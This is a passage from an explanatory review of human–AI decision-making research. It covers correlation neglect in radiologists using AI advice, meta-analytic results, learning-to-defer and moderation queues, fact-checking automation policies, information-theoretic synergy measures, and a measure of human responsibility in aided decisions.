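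The researchers sorted cases by whether taking the AI at face value would move a radiologist in the right direction and by the right amount. In the numbers below, a negative value means the average gap between the radiologist's reported probability and the panel's verdict shrank.

| Effect of taking the AI at face value | Share of cases | Observed change in error | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
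| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes in error, weighted by how common each group is, add up to almost zero. For an ideal user, the weighted changes would add up to a reduction of nearly 0.08, which is large compared with the average error of 0.22.

The theory correctly predicts where the AI helps and where it hurts, which is stronger evidence for correlation neglect than a poor average result would be. This evidence still depends on a statistical reconstruction of what each radiologist knew. The researchers assume that the probabilities she reported without the AI, for all the conditions she assessed, capture everything her reading and the AI's have in common. They preregistered the experiment but not this part of the analysis. The results held under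 other ways of building the panel's verdict, and paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of their data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, who found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

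A current AI would probably be more accurate than CheXpert and might also read the clinical history. Reading the history would give it more of the information radiologists have, so the overlap could change along with the accuracy. The estimates from 2019 software therefore can't be assumed to apply to a current AI.

### Results across 106 experiments

Radiologists could be unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring.

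On average, the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone. In the terms of the identity, the typical penalty was smaller than the typical marginal value, so the advice helped, but not enough for complementarity. The 0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed a benefit over the person alone. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

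The averages also conceal large differences between kinds of task:

| Results included | Pair compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, although it differed significantly from the loss in decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts, which a person can leave to the AI while she supplies the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then made the final decision.

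Cabrera and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between stronger and weaker partners, because their experiments used the same kind of participants and interface for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pairs 69%. When classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

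Vaccaro and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the pattern can arise without that skill. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person who double-counts still gains from every weaker AI as long as overlap is below one half, but falls behind a much stronger one. Someone who gives the AI too little weight would fall behind it too. The pooled results show that people often use advice badly, but they don't show which mistake people make.

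They also can't predict how a particular product will perform. Almost 98% of the variation between the results came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The search ended in June 2023, so none of the experiments could include an AI released after that.

Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn, which matters for the claim that automation is unavoidable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that human–AI pairs tended to do better in studies that told participants whether their answers had been right. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with complementarity when participants got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. People may need to see outcomes before they can tell a sound explanation from one that is only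 convincing. However, the studies also differed in other ways, so only an experiment that varies the feedback could confirm this.

### Telling one mistake from another

Correlation neglect is easy to confuse with other mistakes. Suppose a physician's own evidence puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The AI's evidence would multiply these odds by 4 if it were independent, but because it overlaps with the physician's, it should only double them. The correct odds are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

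| Mistake | What she does | Probability she reports | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation neglect | Multiplies the odds by 4 | 50% | She responds just as strongly to an AI that repeats her evidence as to an equally accurate one that doesn't |
| Overconfidence in her own signal | Treats her own odds as 1 to 8 | 20% | Her probabilities are too extreme even when she works without the AI |
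| Distrust of AI | Multiplies the odds by only 1.4 | 26% | The same advice moves her more when she thinks it comes from an equally accurate colleague |
| Limited attention | Overlooks the AI in half of all cases | 20% or 33%, on average 27% | She ignores the AI completely in some cases and uses it correctly in others |

Distrust and limited attention produce almost the same average here, so a researcher who looks only at averages can't separate them. The 0.26 in the radiology study, for example, could come from radiologists who always gave the AI a quarter of its proper weight or from radiologists who gave it full weight in a quarter of cases. Plotting the changes case by case would help, since inattentive people should leave many of their assessments exactly as they were. Researchers could also make the AI's prediction harder to overlook, which should help inattentive people more than people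 who distrust the AI.

The radiology data rule out distrust as the only mistake. Someone who gives the AI too little weight but makes no other error moves towards the right answer and stops short of it. Any change the AI makes to her decision is therefore an improvement, so she can't do worse with the AI in any group of cases. But the radiologists did worse with the AI when it was uncertain. Few of them expressed distrust in a survey after the experiment, in which 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to be useful in practice.

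Overconfidence is harder to rule out using the estimated weights. A value of 0.88 for d shows that radiologists did not exaggerate their earlier assessment once they saw the AI. But the model takes that assessment as given, so it would not reveal whether it was already too confident. The researchers therefore adjusted each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the panel found the condition, and the pattern of gains and losses remained. They leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI works.

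A hospital needs to know which mistakes its physicians make, because two mistakes can partly cancel out. In the earlier example, with an overlap of 0.67 and an AI precision of 0.3, a physician who double-counts but gives the AI only 26% of its full weight has an expected loss of 0.492, almost as low as the ideal user's 0.491. If training persuades her to trust the AI fully without teaching her about the overlap, her loss rises to 0.511, which is higher than it would be without the AI.

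## Deciding when to show advice, hand over a case or automate

A hospital can benefit from an AI even while its physicians misuse the AI's advice. For each scan, it can let the AI decide, send the scan to a physician without the AI's assessment, or send it with the assessment. According to the first version of the radiology study described earlier, unless radiologists stop making the mistakes the study found, the best policy gives each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023).

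### Learning to defer

Computer scientists study the choice between the first two options under the name "learning to defer". The AI keeps a case unless its expected error exceeds the person's expected error on that case plus the cost of referral:

refer if error(AI) > error(person) + c

The cost c has to be in the same unit as the errors. If a hospital would accept 20 extra readings to prevent one error, c is 1/20, or 0.05.

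In an invented example, an AI errs on 2% of 800 easy cases and 30% of 200 hard ones, and a person errs on 10% of both kinds.

| Who decides | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Person alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI on easy cases, person on hard ones | 16 | 20 | 36 |

The person makes more errors than the AI overall, but referral cuts the AI's errors by more than half because she is better on the hard cases. The 200 referrals prevent 40 errors, or one for every five readings, so referral is worthwhile as long as c is below 0.2.

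Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, trace the idea of handing cases over to people to research from 1957 on classifiers that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. Some newer methods train a classifier together with a "rejector" that chooses which cases to refer. The training minimises the sum of the AI's errors on the cases it keeps, people's errors on the rest, and a penalty for referrals. The classifier can therefore be inaccurate on cases that people will handle without being penalised for those errors.

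Since the person never sees the AI's assessment, she can't double-count it. But any information the AI has about the hard cases goes unused.

### When the referral rule fails

The rule depends on good estimates of difficulty. If the AI in the example still refers 200 cases but only h of them are hard, the total number of errors is 92 − 0.28h. If half are hard, the total is 64. If the AI picks cases at random, about 40 are hard and the total is roughly 81, which is worse than no referral. At least 58 of the 200 have to be hard before referral helps.

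Estimates of the person's error can be wrong too. Someone who errs on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones also has an average error of 10%. Sending her the hard cases would still result in 76 errors, the same as for the AI alone. The organisation therefore needs her error rate on each kind of case.

More data may not correct these estimates, because people review only the cases the AI refers to them. If the AI is confidently wrong about some kind of case, it may never receive the labels that would reveal the mistake. This problem is called selective sampling.

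Even with perfect estimates, there may not be enough reviewers. If the person in the example has time for only 150 of the 200 hard cases, total errors rise from 36 to 46. Social media platforms face a much larger shortage. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. Delay also does harm, because the AI's decision to keep or remove a post stands until a reviewer gets to it.

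Platforms typically send a post for review if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng find two faults in this practice. It ignores how much posts with the same estimate differ, and it doesn't adjust when the queue grows or shrinks. The following invented example shows the first fault. Negative harm means a post is benign, so removing it would be a mistake.

| | Type A | Type B |
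|---|---|---|
| Harm per hour online | +1 or −1, equally likely | +10 (20% of posts) or −5 (80%) |
| Average harm per hour | 0 | −2 |
| Expected hourly loss if the AI keeps it | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected hourly loss if the AI removes it | 0.5 | 4 |
| Lowest loss without review, over 10 hours | 5 | 20 |

Narrow thresholds around zero would send type A to the reviewers and leave type B online, although review prevents four times as much loss for type B. Lykouris and Weng's rule multiplies the figure in the last row by a weight and compares the result with the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of 1, the platform would send type A for review only while fewer than 5 type A posts are waiting, and type B only while fewer than 20 type B posts are. When the queue is short, reviewers therefore also see posts that fixed thresholds would leave to the AI.

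The two researchers measure each policy's excess loss against a benchmark with the same limited number of reviewers. If the AI or the reviewers handle everything, the excess loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay online. Under their rule, it grows at most in proportion to the square root of that time, so if posts stay online 100 times as long, the upper bound rises only tenfold. To counter selective sampling, a second version of the rule reserves one place in the queue for a post of a type that the AI may be classifying wrongly. The reviewer's label improves decisions about all later posts of that type, a benefit that would be left out if each post were considered separately.

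These results come from proofs and simulations. The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that they behave the same way whatever mix of posts they receive. In the screening case, 0.8% of all women have cancer, but about 30% of those the AI flags do. A physician who reads only flagged scans should recall women on much weaker evidence than before, so her old error rates no longer apply.

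In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) estimate how much this matters for fact-checking. They consider a policy in which the AI accepts every statement it rates as more than 58% likely to be true, and people judge the rest without seeing the AI's assessment. They did not test this policy, but they predict from people's record on such statements that people would get 61.2% of them right. The prediction rises to 65.3% after allowing for the fact that people would know a smaller share of the remaining statements is true.

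### Predicting how people will use advice

Agarwal and colleagues want to find the best policy without testing every possible one or needing a theory of why people make mistakes. They call their method a sufficient-statistic approach because one curve, V(x), summarises everything the designer needs to know about people's behaviour. V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x, the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. The designer also needs to know how often the AI gives each probability.

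An AI that acts alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". It should decide a case alone whenever the larger of these two numbers exceeds V(x). That happens only when people underuse the AI's advice, because an ideal user does at least as well as the AI alone.

For the remaining cases, the designer decides how much to reveal. Suppose the AI gives 50% to each statement in one group and 90% to each statement in another group of the same size. The designer could show these figures or show 70% for both groups, which is correct on average. Showing the separate figures gives an accuracy halfway between V(0.5) and V(0.9), while showing 70% gives V(0.7). If the curve V is convex (bends upwards everywhere), merging groups never improves accuracy.

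The curve may bend downwards in places if people stop trying once the AI seems confident. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters were more accurate with a less precise AI. Showing everything is therefore not always the best policy.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, each of 1,501 US participants judged 30 statements from a Wikipedia-based database in which about 65% of statements were true. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4o had no internet access, but the participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

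The participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. These averages conceal a large difference between cases. When the AI gave 50%, people got 62% right, compared with 50% for the AI. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by copying it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave 50%. (The researchers did not vary the pay, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger rewards would have kept people working.)

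V was approximately convex, so the best policy was to let the AI decide when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to show people the exact probability when it was in between. The team then registered the policies they would test in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. In September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies.

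| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |

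The last policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, so people contributed something. Showing them the AI's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI's useful predictions are the confident ones, and those cases were automated. Withholding advice also cut the time people spent per statement from about 20 seconds to 16, averaged over all statements, including the automated ones. This was partly because the policy without advice sent them fewer cases. An organisation could reasonably choose the policy without advice, which is simpler.

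Some organisations want a person to make every decision. Advice then helps much more, adding 3.4 points over no advice, and a display with three levels works as well as one that shows exact probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that statistically combining the AI's probabilities with people's own answers would achieve 75.3%, hardly better than the best policy.

People respond too weakly to the AI's probabilities, so another idea is to exaggerate them, for instance by showing 100% whenever the AI gives at least 75%. If people took the exaggerated figures at face value, the predicted accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unaltered figures. The researchers calculated this effect but did not test it.

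People responded too weakly mainly because they overrated their own evidence. According to a statistical reconstruction that the researchers had not preregistered, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The radiology study found the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs trust outside advice but misjudge their own abilities, though two studies with different tasks are not enough to settle this.

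The August 2026 version of the paper replaced GPT-4o's predictions with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and kept the 2024 curve for people. With web access, the newer model was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would send 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o on the same sample, and its advantage over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people decided every case after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%.

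The study had no new participants, so these figures assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities just as they did to the older one's. The small remaining role for people may also be partly an artefact of the database. When the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

### What if the person and the AI share evidence?

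The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin and colleagues object that this assumption typically fails when human and AI evidence overlap, which is the situation their own model describes.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give an extreme example. Suppose people have the same evidence as the AI. In one batch of statements, the AI's estimate is 50% for each, and people see that estimate. In a second batch, the AI correctly identifies which half of the statements are true, but the designer hides this and shows 50% for every statement. People will get half of the first batch right and all of the second, even though they see the same number both times.

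The assumption holds if the two sources are independent given the truth. It still holds if people weigh the evidence badly or make less effort, as long as these reactions depend only on the displayed probability. In the experiment, people's unaided assessments correlated with the AI's at 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones, so the sources were not quite independent.

The largest prediction error fits this explanation. People without advice were right 68.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 67.3%, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easy for them. The prediction assumed that their evidence was independent of the AI's. If the evidence had been identical, the prediction would have been 73.5%, so the result was about a quarter of the way from independence to complete overlap.

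Agarwal and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, which allows accuracy to depend on the whole spread of AI probabilities behind the displayed number. Their recommended policy is still the best if people do at least as well, on average, when they learn more about the AI's assessment. Nothing in their data contradicts this condition, but finding the best policy would be much harder if the condition fails.

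Overlap is a bigger problem when predicting the results of a policy that hides or merges probabilities, because the prediction relies on the assumption to fill in what people would do. For a policy that shows exact probabilities, the researchers measured V directly. Fact-checking was also a fairly favourable test, since people could search the web and GPT-4o could not. A radiologist and an AI that read the same image probably share more evidence, so a hospital considering hiding the AI's assessment should test that policy directly before adopting it.

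### Giving people only what they lack

Amin and colleagues propose two remedies that change the advice itself. Developers could use residual learning, which trains the AI to predict what people miss, or design an interface that separates new evidence from evidence the person already has.

The model of shared cues shows what each remedy could achieve. In an invented example, the prior has a precision of 1 and each cue adds 0.1. The physician and the AI have 20 cues each, and 12 of those cues are the same.

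| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Physician alone, or original AI alone | 0.333 |
| Physician who double-counts the original AI's evidence | 0.296 |
| Ideal user of the original AI | 0.286 |
| Physician with an AI trained on the 8 cues she lacks | 0.263 |
| That retrained AI alone | 0.556 |

A physician who double-counts gets more help from the retrained AI than an ideal user would get from the original. The original averages the 8 new cues with the 12 old ones into a single output, and even an ideal user can't separate them completely. The retrained AI's evidence doesn't overlap with what the physician already knows, so the physician is correct to treat it as independent.

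However, the retrained AI is much worse on its own. It would do badly on a benchmark and could not take over cases when no physician was available. It also depends on what this physician knows. If a colleague lacks some of the 12 cues that the developers left out, the AI won't supply them.

An interface could reach the same 0.263 with the original AI by showing the average of the 8 new cues separately. It might show, for example, what the laboratory results add to the image the physician has already read. The hospital could still let the full AI decide other cases alone. This is difficult because the system has to know, for each case, what the physician has already taken into account. A system that succeeds would also raise the precision at which the AI alone outperforms the pair.

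Amin and colleagues tested neither remedy. The closest evidence on interfaces comes from the house-price experiment described earlier, where highlighting the features that gave the AI new information seemed to help people use it. But the display did not separate that information from the rest, so the experiment tested only part of the proposal.

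## Measuring what a person and an AI know only together

In most of the examples so far, each party alone has had some evidence about the state. Sometimes neither does, and only their combined information reveals the answer. In an invented example, a physician knows which of two drugs a patient takes, and an AI has read which of two gene variants the patient carries. All four combinations of drug and variant are equally common.

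| Physician knows | AI knows | Dangerous reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | Variant 1 | Yes |
| Drug 1 | Variant 2 | No |
| Drug 2 | Variant 1 | No |
| Drug 2 | Variant 2 | Yes |

The patient is safe only if the drug's number and the gene's number differ, a rule that computer scientists call exclusive-or. The chance of a reaction is 50% whichever drug the physician sees, and it is also 50% whichever version of the gene the AI sees. Each signal alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the reaction, while the two together determine it and carry 1 bit.

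### Four parts and three equations

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides what two signals reveal about a state into four parts. Un(H) is the information that only the person has, and Un(A) is what only the AI has. Red is redundant information, which both have. Syn is synergy, which appears only when someone combines the two signals. If I(H; Y) is the mutual information between the person's signal and the state, then

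I(H; Y) = Un(H) + Red

I(A; Y) = Un(A) + Red

I(H, A; Y) = Un(H) + Un(A) + Red + Syn

Researchers can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns. They therefore have to define one of them, usually redundancy, before they can calculate the others.

The drug example gives the same result under any definition that rules out negative parts. The first two quantities are zero, so Un(H), Un(A) and Red must all be zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

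The specialist clinic described earlier, where half the patients are ill, is more typical. There the physician's flag alone carries 0.46 bits about the illness, the AI's flag alone also carries 0.46, and the two together carry 0.72. It follows that redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.20 bits. But the equations fit both of these splits, and every split in between:

| | Only the person | Only the AI | Redundant | Synergistic |
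|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most redundancy possible | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Least redundancy possible | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0 |

A researcher could therefore report 0.26 bits of synergy or none at all from the same patients.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, mostly use a definition called minimum mutual information:

Red = the smaller of I(H; Y) and I(A; Y)

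This gives the first row of the table. It is the largest possible redundancy, and because synergy rises with redundancy in the equations, it also gives the largest possible synergy.

Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, object that such a rule compares only the amount of information each source has, regardless of its content. Suppose the physician knows whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the AI knows whether the infection is resistant to it. The state consists of these two facts, which are independent and each true with probability one half. Each party has one bit that the other lacks, but the minimum rule counts one redundant bit, one synergistic bit and no unique information.

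A definition that Kolchinsky published in 2022 gets this case right but fails on a slight variation. If no patient has both problems and the other three combinations are equally common, it gives a synergy of −0.25 bits, which is hard to interpret. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, so a synergy figure means little unless the definition used is also given.

### People answering questions with a chatbot

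Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people alone got about 56% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, so the weaker model helped almost as much.

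The data probably come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a public dataset with the same two models and the same subjects, collected from paid online participants. Each participant answered three multiple-choice questions alone and nine with a chatbot. Some tried each of the nine alone first, while others went straight to the chatbot. Everyone had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked.

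In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would call this "augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for pairs that outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for the gain over the person alone. Both definitions compare scores, so neither refers to synergistic information, which is a property of signals.

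Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory to separate people's skill at working with the AI from their general skill. This method from educational testing estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with the AI, and found that the two were distinct.

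People who were better at working out what others know and think, a skill called theory of mind, did better with the chatbot but not when working alone. The university's article describes participants who asked for help with "this question" without including the question. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

Riedl and Rosas add that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from the AI. The estimate is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a considerable benefit is also possible. The study measured theory of mind but did not try to change it. People who write clearly might score higher on it and also write better prompts, in which case training in perspective-taking might not help.

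### Do better answers prove synergy?

Riedl and Rosas argue that these results imply synergy even if nobody calculates the four parts. They try to show that the other three parts can't explain people's improvement.

The AI's unique information can't exceed the total information in its signal. On questions the AI could not solve alone, Riedl and Rosas take that total to be about zero. People still improved on these questions, with a coefficient of 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01). If the coefficient is in log odds, as is common in item response models, it would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 69%. People who gained more on the questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on those it couldn't, which would be surprising if they had only copied its answers.

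Redundant information can't exceed what either party knows alone, so it should also be close to zero on questions that are hard for both. On the person's unique information, Riedl and Rosas point out that a person's ability with the AI differs from their ability alone, and that people improved even on questions neither party could solve alone. They attribute what remains to synergy.

The weakest step is inferring that an AI that could not solve a question has no information about it. Suppose a question has four possible answers. The AI correctly explains why two of them are impossible, then picks the wrong one of the other two. It gets no credit on a benchmark. But someone who knows nothing about the subject can read the explanation, guess between the remaining two answers and be right half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Her improvement comes entirely from information that the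 AI had and she didn't.

How researchers ask a question also affects whether it counts as one the AI "could not solve." When Chang and colleagues required the models to answer with a single letter, the models' scores differed from the scores of people using the models by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. A model may therefore fail a question in one test and solve it in a conversation.

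Riedl and Rosas also report that people answered incorrectly alone but correctly with the AI on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest. They see this as a sign that redundancy falls as questions get harder. But people have fewer wrong answers to correct on easy questions, so part of the increase would occur even if redundancy stayed the same.

Another problem is that the AI may only remind people of things they already know. Riedl and Rosas reply that such knowledge is synergistic by definition, because it appears only when the person and the AI interact. That depends on what H stands for. If H is the answer a person gives alone, it leaves out the forgotten knowledge. But if H is everything she knows, it already includes that knowledge, and the AI only helped her use it.

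A question on a paper checklist, such as "Has the patient recently changed medication?", may remind a physician of something she heard in the consultation and so improve her diagnosis. The checklist can't solve any case alone, so her improvement would pass the test that Riedl and Rosas apply to the AI. But the checklist is identical for every patient, so it carries no information about any of them, even in combination with another signal, and its synergy in the equations is exactly zero.

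An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving some people a fixed list of prompts, or more time, instead of a chatbot. If they improved as much as the people who used the chatbot, the chatbot's benefit would come from helping people remember what they already knew, and a hospital could get the same benefit for less money.

According to Riedl and Rosas, the original study also calculated a formal decomposition and found positive synergy. This is more direct evidence than the argument by elimination, but it still depends on the chosen definition of redundancy and on good estimates. Riedl and Rosas warn that simple estimates of mutual information tend to be too high, which inflates the measured synergy. The behavioural results make it unlikely that people were only copying the AI's answers, but they are much weaker evidence that the answers came from information neither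 party had alone.

### When a bit is worth nothing

The decomposition is closely related to the value of information under log loss, where value equals mutual information. The marginal value of the AI's advice is then

v(A|H) = Un(A) + Syn

and its value alone is Un(A) + Red. Under log loss, two signals are therefore complements when synergy exceeds redundancy and substitutes when it is smaller. This comparison doesn't require a definition of redundancy, because the equations fix the difference between the two.

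With other losses, signals that are substitutes when measured in bits can be complements for the decision. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people, the physician and the AI make independent errors. When errors are independent, redundancy exceeds synergy by the mutual information between the two signals, so the flags are substitutes in bits. They are still complements for the treatment decision, because neither flag alone justifies treatment and both together do.

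A synergistic bit can also be worthless. In the drug example, suppose that giving the drug to someone who would react and withholding it from someone who wouldn't each carry a loss of 1. Without the combined information, the physician makes the wrong choice for half of her patients, so the bit is worth 0.5 per patient. Now suppose the reaction is a faint rash that would never make her change the prescription. The person and the AI still have 1 bit of synergy, but it has no value. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (2025) avoids this problem by counting information only to the extent that it could improve the decision.

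The decomposition separates the AI's unique information, Un(A), from the synergy, while v(A|H) combines them. The AI can act on Un(A) without the person, but it can't act on the synergy until one party gives its information to the other. A hospital that automates the decision therefore keeps the AI's unique information but loses the synergy.

### Why synergy makes errors hard to catch

Riedl and Rosas describe redundancy as robust, because several sources provide the same information, and synergy as fragile, because it can disappear when a single source fails. The experimental evidence they cite comes from language models, where disabling the most synergistic components harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. Two invented pairs with equal accuracy illustrate how the same logic applies to a person and an AI.

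In the drug example, suppose the AI misreads the gene in 10% of cases. In the other pair, a physician and an AI read the same image for signs of a disease. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Drug and gene | Two readers of one image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy if the AI is unavailable | 50% | 90% |
| Share of the AI's errors that cause a disagreement | 0% | 90% |

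The physician who knows only the drug can't catch any of the AI's errors, because both gene variants are equally consistent with what she knows. The physician who reads the image disagrees with the AI in 18% of cases, including 90% of the cases the AI gets wrong. She can't tell from the disagreement alone who is wrong, so her accuracy doesn't improve at first. But if a reliable third reader settles the disagreements, the only errors left are the 1% of cases in which both are wrong in the same way.

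To catch an AI's errors, a person therefore needs her own evidence about the same question, and her errors must differ from the AI's. One remedy that Amin and colleagues propose conflicts with this. In the example with 20 cues each, training the AI on only the 8 cues the physician lacks gives her the most new information, but it removes the 12 shared cues she could use to check its work. An interface that shows the new evidence separately, next to the AI's reading of the shared evidence, would be safer. If the AI misreads a shadow that she can see, she has reason to doubt its reading of the laboratory results she can't check.

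### How much of the decision is the person's

A similar calculation can show how much a person contributes to a decision that is formally hers. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ask what responsibility remains with someone who gets all her information through an automated system. Their measure, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that the automation does not settle. If the outcome is the final decision d,

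responsibility = (average entropy of d given the AI's output) / (entropy of d)

The result is 0 if the AI's output always determines the decision and 1 if it gives no information about the decision. This measures causal responsibility, which may differ from legal or moral responsibility.

In an invented case, an AI recommends treatment for half of a clinic's patients. A physician signs every decision and may overrule any recommendation. Suppose she overrules the same fraction of recommendations to treat as of recommendations not to treat. The entropy of her decisions is then 1 bit, and her responsibility depends only on how often she overrules the AI:

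| Recommendations she overrules | Her responsibility |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 4 | 81% |

A physician who overrules one AI recommendation in 1,000 has full formal authority, but the AI's output removes 99% of the uncertainty about what she will do. Her signature therefore gives the hospital almost no evidence of human control.

The measure doesn't depend on whether the physician was right. A physician who overrules a random tenth of the AI's recommendations gets the same 47% as one who overrules exactly the tenth that are wrong. A single correct intervention among 1,000 patients might save a life and still count for only 1%. As with synergy, the bits have to be weighted by the loss.

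Douer and Meyer's model is normative, meaning it calculates the responsibility of someone who uses the system as well as possible. They compare this with people's measured contribution and with how responsible people feel. The 2018 paper cites a first experiment in which the model also predicted how much responsibility people actually took on. It leaves time pressure and the effect of errors in the model's inputs to future work. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) presents a demonstration of the model as a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation for later.

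A hospital that relies on physicians to catch the AI's errors can't tell from a low responsibility score whether a physician is checking the AI's recommendations. One physician may examine every image carefully and reach the AI's answer independently, while another approves whatever the AI recommends without looking at the image. As long as the AI is right, both score close to zero. The hospital could tell them apart by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation into a test case and seeing who overrules it.

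## How much a person can convey and check

A person who works with an AI has to tell it what she wants and check what it has done. Her time and attention limit both, even if she is careful and the AI is capable.

### From what she wants to what she says

Suppose developers train an AI that drafts radiology reports, and a physician rates the drafts. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a preprint by an independent researcher, models such a person as a channel with two stages:

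what she wants (W) → what she judges (J) → what she expresses (F)

Information can get lost both when a person checks an AI's draft and when she gives feedback on it. She may read too quickly to notice a vague sentence she would have disliked. Or she may notice it, but the feedback form only offers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Free text can convey more but is harder to write. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed developers who use AI agents to write software. One of them compared writing a prompt to making up a coherent story in about 15 seconds.

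The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out, for each use of the channel. A form with two buttons carries at most 1 bit per click. If the physician presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whichever one she meant, the capacity is only 0.53 bits, because a 10% chance of error has an entropy of 0.47 bits. (Shannon's definition takes the maximum over everything one could send. Cao instead takes the person's wants as given and asks how much of them the best judging and expressing she is capable of would preserve.)

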